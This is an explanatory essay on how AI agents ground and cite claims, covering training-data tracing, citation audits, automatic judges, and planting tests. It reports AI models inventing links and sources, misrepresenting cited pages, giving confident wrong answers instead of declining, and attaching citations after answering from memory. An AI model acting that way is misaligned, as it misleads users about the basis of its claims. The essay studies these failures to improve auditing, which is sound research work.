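People routinely break strict grounding requirements. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't tell you where they learned it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep track of their reasons, and would have to give up almost everything they believe if they dropped every belief whose grounds they had forgotten. In his view, people are entitled to keep such a belief until they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

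Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) gives the example of Sally, who once read in the New York Times that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. If she had read it in a tabloid instead, she would remember just as little and feel just as sure, but Goldman would no longer call her belief justified. Whether it is justified depends on where she read it, which she can't remember.

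A language model is in Sally's position for nearly everything in its memory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) compares ways of storing knowledge and credits writing, but not oral tradition or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with preserving provenance. A claim from model memory can be well founded even though the model can't give its source. But an auditor who sees only the claim can't tell whether the model learned it from a reliable source, like the Times, or an unreliable one, like the tabloid.

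Harman's rule for giving up beliefs is also hard to apply to a model. A person who remembers reading an article can drop what they learned from it when they find out it was a hoax. A model has no comparable record of which beliefs came from which page, so it may keep those beliefs even after it is told about the hoax.

### Tracing a fact to training text

A model's developer may still have every page that the model trained on. Researchers use those pages to search for text that matches an answer, or to estimate which passages made the model more likely to give that answer.

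*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and retrieves up to ten snippets of that text for each. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found pages with the same words, with links to the originals.

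Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A match can still be a useful lead. For the bridge, it might lead to an old forum post that gives the year as 1927 and explains how the writer knew.

Estimating influence is harder. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and tested it on 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, calculates how training on a passage and training on a fact would each shift the model's parameters, then scores the passage by how closely the two shifts align. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard word-matching search, and with Gecko, which matches passages by meaning.

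The researchers first checked whether any of a method's top ten passages stated the fact. Then they trained the model for one more step on each passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

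So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that influence the model most. TrackStar had an advantage in the last column, because it estimates nearly the same thing that the extra training step measures. But in a separate test on Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

Some influential passages seem to have helped the model guess. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. If so, it was right partly by luck, as Wilma was about Barney's conference. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow and train on more text, though the gap between influencing an answer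 and stating the fact remained in their largest model.

Part of the gap is measurement error. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. Standard influence methods often missed those documents, especially when many of them repeated a fact. One method, TRAK, recovered about 90% of the documents when each fact appeared in only one, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty.

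Yu and colleagues found two causes. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few words carry the fact. They also give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, because of how the usual training loss behaves:

∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_nlo

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, and ∇ marks the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. L_CE is the usual loss, cross-entropy, and L_nlo is an alternative, negative log-odds. If the model predicts the key word with a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the alternative's. Switching to the alternative and counting only each document's highest-scoring words recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true source documents.

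The same effect may explain some of what Chang and colleagues saw. Their extra training step came at the end of training, when a passage from which the model had already learned a fact might have had little further effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make the general point that data can help form an ability and add little afterwards. A more direct test is to remove documents and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this and found that influence methods could identify documents whose removal substantially changed the model's factual answers. Those methods also beat word matching at finding the relevant documents, unlike in earlier tests where questions and documents shared more wording.

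Even a perfect trace would explain only why the model gives an answer. Matlin and colleagues distinguish data that shaped an output from sources that support it. If a trace led from "1927" to a page about bridges in general, a reader would understand the model better but still have no more evidence of when this bridge opened.

### What a strict rule costs

An agent that must delete every claim it can't cite will delete true claims too. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) reports a benchmark in which about 71% of claims that rested only on model memory were correct. The loss is greatest on subjects like surr, where most of what people know is unpublished.

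Automatic enforcement can also cause needless refusals. One method Basu tested compared the wording of each claim with the output of the agent's tools. It flagged 18% of error-free responses, often because a correct claim was a paraphrase. If an operator had blocked every flagged response, the agent would have withheld those correct answers.

A strict rule also encourages weak citations. Redi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Wikipedia editors add references mainly to protect text that others might remove. Similar pressure can lead an agent to post-rationalize. When the claim is common knowledge, the page it cites will often be poor, because careful publications seldom state what everybody knows. The reader is better off with no link than with one that makes a trivia site look like the basis of the answer.

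At worst, the agent invents a source. Mason and Anand (2026) report in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that the models they tested generated fabricated citations more confidently than real ones.

### What to write when there is no source

Instead of citing a page, an agent can show how it derived a claim, report what it observed, label the claim as model memory, or abstain. The reader then needs to know which of these the agent has done. Basu adapts a classification from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which studied how people come to know things, and pairs each kind of claim with a check:

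- For direct tool output, compare the claim with the record of the tool call.
- For an inference, check that the premises appear in that record.
- For a comparison, check that the two things are comparable.
- For outside testimony, check that the agent fetched the source.
- For an absence, check that the search came back empty.
- Flag anything else as ungrounded.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, look instead at how a statement relates to the text behind it. They gave four commercial systems a report on an invented company and asked for its revenue. One system quoted the figure, $847.2 million, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third restated it, assuming that "revenue" meant the report's "total revenue". A simple test of support would pass all three. Sarkar and colleagues propose telling readers whether a statement is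 a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, an induction (a generalisation from cases) or a deduction that needs added assumptions.

Both schemes help with the bridge whose opening record burned. Suppose the agent finds a bus timetable from June 1929 with a route across the bridge, a recorded interview with the woman who cut the ribbon, and opening dates for five other bridges of the same design.

| What the agent could write | Basu's class | Relation to the text |
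|---|---|---|
| "The bridge was open by June 1929, if buses were running as the timetable shows." | Inference | Deduction with an added assumption |
| "The woman who cut the ribbon recalls that it was in 1927." | Testimony | Paraphrase |
| "Five bridges of the same design opened between 1925 and 1929, so this one probably did too." | Comparison | Induction |
| "My searches of the county register and the state newspaper archive found no opening date." | Absence | None, since no text states it |
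| "From memory, and unchecked: 1927." | Ungrounded | None |

The user asked only whether the bridge opened before 1930, so the agent can answer "probably yes" based on the timetable and leave the exact year open. A rule that requires a page stating the conclusion would be too strict here, because the reader can see both the evidence and its weak point, which is that the bus company may have printed the timetable before the bridge was ready. The interview makes that less likely, so the agent should cite the recording even though nobody has published an article about it.

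Sarkar and colleagues have proposed their scheme but not yet tested it. They worry that annotators may not apply the categories consistently, since almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption. Basu has tested his system, though on responses with deliberately planted errors, and it caught 82.3% of the inferences presented as fact. It relies partly on the model to label its own claims, and a model could label a guess as tool output. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for signs in a model's internal activity of whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text.

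A label such as "from memory" shouldn't include the model's own confidence estimate unless that estimate has been tested. Mason and Anand had models from four families rate their confidence in their answers. They scored these ratings on a scale where 1 means correct answers always received higher confidence than wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so wrong answers generally received higher confidence than correct ones. The spread of probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words was a better guide, scoring 0.757, but many users of commercial models can't see those probabilities.

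Abstaining has its own difficulty, which Mason and Anand set out in a short proof. Imagine two worlds in which a user asks the same question, q, about a researcher's 2021 study. In one world the study exists, and an honest model should give its conclusion, r. In the other it doesn't, and the model should abstain, written ⊥. Allow a small error rate, ε. If the model sees only the question, its response probabilities, π, are the same in both worlds, and honesty requires

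π(r | q) ≥ 1 − ε and π(⊥ | q) ≥ 1 − ε

These add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is impossible when ε is below 0.5 because the total would exceed 1. The proof assumes the model is identical in both worlds, but a real model trained in a world with the study might have read about it. The problem is therefore most serious for matters that the training text barely mentions.

A search helps when it finds something that would be more likely under one answer than the other. The timetable helps date the bridge because a company would be less likely to print that route in June 1929 if the bridge didn't open until 1931. The empty newspaper search is almost no evidence for either year (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because the fire destroyed the paper's files and an agent would find nothing whichever year the ceremony took place. If that search were all the agent had, it should report where it looked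 and decline to answer.

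## Checking that the cited page exists and says what is claimed

To check a cited answer, an auditor can split it into single claims, open the page cited for each one, find the passage that bears on the claim, and judge whether the passage supports it.

The first step is to split the answer into separate claims, because one sentence often contains several and a page may support only some of them. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents SourceCheckup, which automates all four steps for medical answers. According to one answer, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic profile develop disease from iron overload. SourceCheckup split this into two claims, one for each sex. A doctor reviewed 330 claims that SourceCheckup had extracted and found all of them in the original answers, along with six that it had missed.

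Carelessly splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning, so each claim has to keep its dates and hedges. If an answer reads "The bridge is probably the oldest in the county" and the software drops "probably", the auditor tests a stronger claim than the agent made.

### Opening the page

If a link is dead, either the page has gone offline or the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks dead links against the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counts an address as invented if the archive has no copy of it. This can mislabel a real page that the archive never saved.

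Across ten models and agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% appeared to be invented. The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. That gap is due to Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

This step is easy to automate. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool to use as they wrote, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

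However, a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the pages were on the right topic, and whether the facts in the report matched the page. The strongest models scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39–77% for factual accuracy.

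Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, trace this kind of gap to search components, which rank passages by similarity of topic. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom therefore brings up papers that mention both, including those that found no effect. An agent that cites the top result may be citing a relevant page that contradicts its claim.

### The "according to" test

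The usual standard for the last step is Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let P be the cited passage or passages, s a sentence and t the time at which someone reads it. The sentence is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

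"According to P, s"

where s has its meaning at time t.

The sentence must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, so the auditor uses the conversation to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." If the cited passage gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, the sentence passes even though the passage never gives his age, because the reader can work it out. Whether a page supports a sentence can also depend on the time, as with "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". He died in November 2001, so a page with that date supports the sentence today but would not have supported it in 2010.

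Rashkin and colleagues chose not to judge whether a sentence is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so a sentence repeating the clerk's wrong date from the county register would pass. Wu and colleagues made the same choice for medicine. They argue that even experts can disagree about whether a medical claim is correct, but a reader who is shown the right passage can judge the source for themselves.

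### Scoring a whole answer

To compare systems, researchers need to turn these judgments into scores. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, with two measures that later audits have widely adapted. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support a statement.

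ALCE treats each sentence as a statement. Write sᵢ for a statement, Cᵢ for the set of passages it cites, and φ(A, s) for a judge that returns 1 if text A implies s and 0 if it doesn't. The judge in ALCE is a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A statement has a recall of 1 when it cites at least one passage and

φ(all of Cᵢ together, sᵢ) = 1

Otherwise its recall is 0. A citation c is irrelevant when it can't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it:

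φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The final recall score is the average over statements, and the final precision score is the average over citations.

Here is an invented answer of four sentences about the bridge.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
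| The old bridge opened in 1928. | Register ("opened 1928"); walking guide (no date) | 1 | Register 1, guide 0 |
| It is older than the mill. | Register; mill's website ("opened 1930") | 1 | Register 1, website 1 |
| It was the first steel bridge in the county. | Tourism page ("one of the first steel bridges in the county") | 0 | Tourism page 0 |
| It has a single lane. | None | 0 | No citation to score |

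Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Both citations in the second sentence count because the two pages support its comparison together, but neither does alone.

Now suppose that the mill's date is right and that the bridge actually opened in 1931, has one lane, and was the county's first steel bridge. Then the check has passed two false sentences and failed two true ones.

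Gao and colleagues had an early version of ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, citation recall (the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages) was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages first. Yet the answers from memory contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as the 40.4% in the answers written after reading.

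A system can get almost perfect citation scores just by copying out the top search result and citing it, even if the answer isn't useful. ALCE therefore also measures whether the answer reads well and covers the question.

### What the audits found

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether AI search tools could find the page an excerpt came from. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. To keep the task easy, they chose excerpts that brought up the original article within the first three results when pasted into Google.

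The tools seldom declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

SourceCheckup tested the next step, whether the cited sources support the claims. Wu and colleagues generated 1,200 medical questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference site UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They counted a claim as supported if any source in the same answer supported it, a looser standard than ALCE's. GPT-4 with web search produced working links 99% of the time, but its sources supported only 69% of its claims, and only 54% of its answers were fully supported, meaning every claim had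 support. For four models without search, between 8% and 23% of answers were fully supported.

Those models are long gone, so their scores probably matter less now than the variation between questions. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions and around 30% of its answers to the Reddit ones. A single page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources. An operator who tests an agent on well-defined questions may therefore overestimate how well it will do with real users.

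Research agents add another difficulty because most consist of several agents that pass notes to one another. One agent summarises pages, another combines the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) compares this process to a game of telephone. It reports tests of the three top-ranked open-source systems on 20 research tasks, in which each faulty sentence was traced to the agent that introduced the fault.

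| System | Citation recall | Errors in which an agent added content its inputs didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

The remaining errors were lost, missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a web page. By contrast, TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly attached precise invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. A low recall score can therefore mean that a system loses citations or that it invents claims, and an auditor has to look at the failures to find out which.

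Adding one line to the AI-Q orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information, raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks. The standard errors are three to four points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

### Whether the source suits the question

Checking that a page supports a claim also doesn't establish whether the page is a good source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for what the user intends to do. For example, a marketing blog can fully support a claim about a vitamin dose and still be a poor basis for deciding to take that dose.

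Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten search-equipped models and analysed 761,495 citations. A language model scored how faithfully each sentence reflected its source. Two other scores came from tables checked by human experts. One rated how well each type of source suits each subject, so that a personal blog scores lower on medicine than on cooking. The other compared the page's purpose with the question's, to catch mismatches such as a promotional page cited for a factual question.

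By these measures, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source. Only 5.1% failed on purpose. The first two problems tended to trade off between models:

- GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source for only 8.0% of citations, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the source.
- Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources least often, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations came from unsuitable types.

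Unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common for questions about health, money and similar high-stakes subjects as for other questions. The rate of misrepresentation depended mostly on the model and hardly on the kind of question. In SourceCheckup, where the questions differed much more in form, the rate did depend on the kind of question.

Users would struggle to notice any of this from the answers. All ten models reached the same conclusion when asked about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations failed the fidelity check. Depending on the model, 71–96% of responses contained at least one citation that failed on some measure.

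The suitability score is blunt because it rates the type of publication, not the page. A careful blog post by a pharmacologist would fail, and so would the only blog that explains how a local bridge got its date. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and forums were over-represented among the pages they missed, so they think the true failure rates are probably higher.

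### How often people misquote

Human authors also misreport their sources, and medicine has the best data on how often. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which reviewers compared about 32,000 statements in the medical literature with the references cited for them. They found errors in 16.9% of the statements. In 8.0% of the statements the error was major, meaning that the reference didn't support the claim at all.

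One author wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the original paper had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rate of citation errors has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

Older reviews give higher figures. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total at 25.4%. Much of the difference arises because many studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. With a corrected count, the studies in the 2015 review give 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reports 14.5% after a similar correction.

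The closest figure for AI comes from the Stack Exchange audit, in which 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source. That is nearly twice the human rate, though the best model's rate of 12.3% is below it. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the medical reviewers counted minor errors, whereas Seo and colleagues counted only the two lowest scores on a five-point scale. The 8.0% rate of major human errors may therefore be the fairer benchmark. The subjects and judges also differed. The human figures cannot be compared with citation recall, because the medical studies did not count claims that lacked a needed citation.

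### Where automatic judges go wrong

Checking 761,495 citations by hand is impractical, so most of these audits used a language model to judge whether each source supported its claim. In SourceCheckup, the judge agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with one another (85%). ALCE's judge matched human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Hirsch and colleagues' judge also had to name the type of error, and it matched people on 76% of 50 sentences.

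The prior odds affect how far we can trust a judge that is 85% accurate, as they did with the local historian's reports. Suppose an agent writes 200 sentences, 180 of them properly supported, and the judge is wrong about 15% of the good sentences and 15% of the bad ones. It flags 17 of the 20 bad sentences but also 27 good ones, so most of its flags are false alarms, and the measured support rate is 78% when the true rate is 90%. Flags are more trustworthy when the agent is worse. When doctors reviewed 110 GPT-4 claims that SourceCheckup had flagged as unsupported, they agreed with 105 of the flags. As agents improve, auditors therefore need better judges or more human review.

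Judges also make systematic errors about partial support, and can be either too strict or too lenient. Suppose one page supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it. ALCE's judge can only answer yes or no, so it marks the second citation as irrelevant, though a human annotator would give it credit. A more lenient judging prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, accepts a citation as relevant if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. The tourism page would probably pass under that rule, even though "one of the first steel bridges" does not mean "the first". Splitting sentences into single claims reduces this problem but can't remove it, because "the first steel bridge" is already a single claim.

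Judges can miss a lost qualification for the same reason, since nearly all the words match. The qualification may also be lost before the judge sees the text. Research systems often store short extracts of pages, and in the systems Hirsch and colleagues examined, about 4–6% of the sampled extracts had lost context they needed. An auditor who compares a claim only with the extract will not notice what is missing.

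A page can change or vanish between the agent's visit and the audit. In one case a model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source for its question, at a US government address that had been shut down months earlier. To avoid penalising agents for such changes, Hirsch and colleagues judged claims against the text saved in each system's log. A page can also become outdated without changing. If a council page from 2019 lists the bridge as open to lorries, a judge that only compares texts will accept it as support for "the bridge is open to lorries" in 2026, so the auditor has to compare the dates too.

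Inferences are the hardest to judge consistently. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. A strict judge could reject the claim because the passage never gives the total, and a lenient one could accept it without noticing the assumption about editions. The judge's instructions should specify which inferences to allow.

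An automatic score is therefore most useful to an operator for comparing versions of an agent under the same judge. Before anyone relies on the score itself, someone should check by hand a sample of both the claims the judge passed and the claims it flagged.

### True pages that answer a different question

Even a perfect judge of whether a page supports a claim can miss an error when the answer relies on an accurate page about something slightly different. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this *Lazy Grounding*. In their example, a user asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong one. The agent finds a page that correctly names the film first announced and gives that film as the winner.

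The August 2026 study used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. A language model rewrote each question into a similar one with a different answer. The researchers then created documents containing the rewritten question, its correct answer and some background, and mixed them into the agent's search results. Everything the documents said about the rewritten question was true, but the agent had to answer the original one.

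Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, covering three models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi Deep Research on the XBench benchmark. In 27% of its XBench runs, it gave the answer to the neighbouring question. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark. In a sample of 100 XBench runs for each model, Tongyi opened at least one of the added documents in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

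These figures measure how easily such pages mislead an agent, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the documents to match the questions closely and inserted them directly into the search results, so the documents never had to rank in a real search engine. The documents' question-and-answer format added only a little to the effect, however. In a separate test with Tongyi, the agent adopted the neighbouring answer in 23% of runs when the documents had an explicit answer field and in 19% when they were ordinary prose.

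The same thing could happen with the bridge. Suppose a newspaper correctly reported that the mayor laid the foundation stone in 1928. A user asks when the bridge opened, and the agent answers "1928" with a link to the newspaper. The page exists and contains the year, so a judge that looks only for the year will pass the citation. The agent might also write "Work on the bridge began in 1928, so yes, it opened before 1930." The newspaper fully supports the only cited claim, that work began in 1928, but the conclusion is wrong if the work took three years.

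Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The model then adopted the neighbouring answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%, but its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The instruction is worth including, but an auditor can't assume that the agent followed it. The auditor should write the answer as a full sentence with every condition in the user's question, and apply the "according to" test to that sentence. In the bridge example, the sentence is "The old bridge opened in 1928", which a report about the bridge's foundation stone doesn't support.

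## Checking that the agent used the source it cites

A citation can pass the "according to" test even if the agent post-rationalized, meaning that it answered from model memory and then attached a matching page. An auditor who compares the text with the page still can't tell whether the agent relied on it, because the text would look the same either way.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped produce it. Their example is a question about Germany's capital, which a model can answer from memory. One retrieved document gives the capital as Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and cites that document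 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. Checking whether the cited document supports the statement would catch only the incorrect citation.

When software attaches passages to a finished answer, the citations are always post-rationalized, because the passages can't have influenced the answer. Gao and colleagues' software did this with answers ChatGPT had written from memory. Many current systems write each citation along with its sentence, which makes faithful citation possible but doesn't ensure it.

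### The planting test

To find out what a model relied on, researchers change the documents and check how the output changes. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or make the model use other evidence. Adding irrelevant text to another document should not change which document the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues' planting test uses irrelevant text. They ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give cited answers:

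1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its input.
4. The researchers look for the phrase in the new answer and check whether the model now cites the doctored passage for it.

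Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage adds no information about penguins, so a model that then cites the passage has probably just matched words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 55% when the first answer had cited the passage for something else, and 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it.

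Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited the plant in the kind of passage where planting worked best, not the share of its ordinary citations that it attached afterwards. It also counts only the new answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63–70% of the total. With random documents, for instance, the researchers built 1,344 cases. The model repeated the phrase in 936 of them and cited the plant in 116 of those.

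### Adding a control

A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the plant, so Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It answered from five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted a sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, counted in characters.

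In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

The control is the same input without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

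In the main version of the test, the researchers put the four planted words in a passage that the first answer did not cite. Removing those words restores the original input, and the researchers ran the model so that the same input always gave the same output, so the control rate is zero by design. In another version, they swapped in a passage from a different question and had to measure the control rate. Without the planted words, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

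The control made the biggest difference when the claim was planted in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When any citation of that passage counted, the baseline model cited it in 79–90% of cases. This doesn't show widespread post-rationalization, because the control rate was 100%: the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the attributable rate was 11–20%.

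Even the main version of the test needs a measured control when the agent is commercial, because its output varies from run to run. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the searches of an agent running on GPT-5.4 and had it write the final answers again from identical material. In 15% of cases, it changed its choice of whether to cite a given page. They also found that rewriting a page with headings and lists increased its citations by an average of 0.5 per answer, even though a rival page supported the same fact. These counts measure which page the agent visibly credits, which may not be the page the model relied on.

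### What training for correct answers does

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same baseline model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test.

| Question set | Baseline | 95% interval | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
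|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences causes RAGTruth's lower rates.

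None of the agents cited more faithfully than the baseline. Chance could explain all the differences for Search-R1 and ReSearch. R-Search did slightly worse on every set, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. The study could reliably detect only shifts of about seven points or more, so it could have missed an improvement from 14% to 10%.

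This is probably because an agent still earns the full reward when its answer is right but its citation is wrong. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows the plant. Nobody has reported trying this, but rewards can change how models cite. *RSAT* (2026) describes training small models to cite table cells, partly through a reward for faithfulness. Without that reward, one model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, and its citations were well formed but essentially random. Random citations would also fail a test of whether the cited cells support the claim, so this result doesn't establish that the reward made the model use the cells it cited.

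Khan and Bhuyan's results come from small models that were given fixed passages. The agents had learned to run their own searches but could not do so here. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the baseline. The answers it did give may not be typical.

The test also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, where the model cites a passage because it contains matching words. A model that answers from memory and then picks the best supporting passage would pass. The test may also flag a citation that was originally faithful. The model could have learned who played the Joker from the passage about Ledger, then cited the passage about the cartoon because the words were now there too. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the doctored passage might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Their figure of roughly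 one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia material is therefore better read as the share of citations that can be moved by adding four stray words to another passage.

### Changing the fact instead

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

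Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation. For example, after the researchers changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the source text, one answer still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages.

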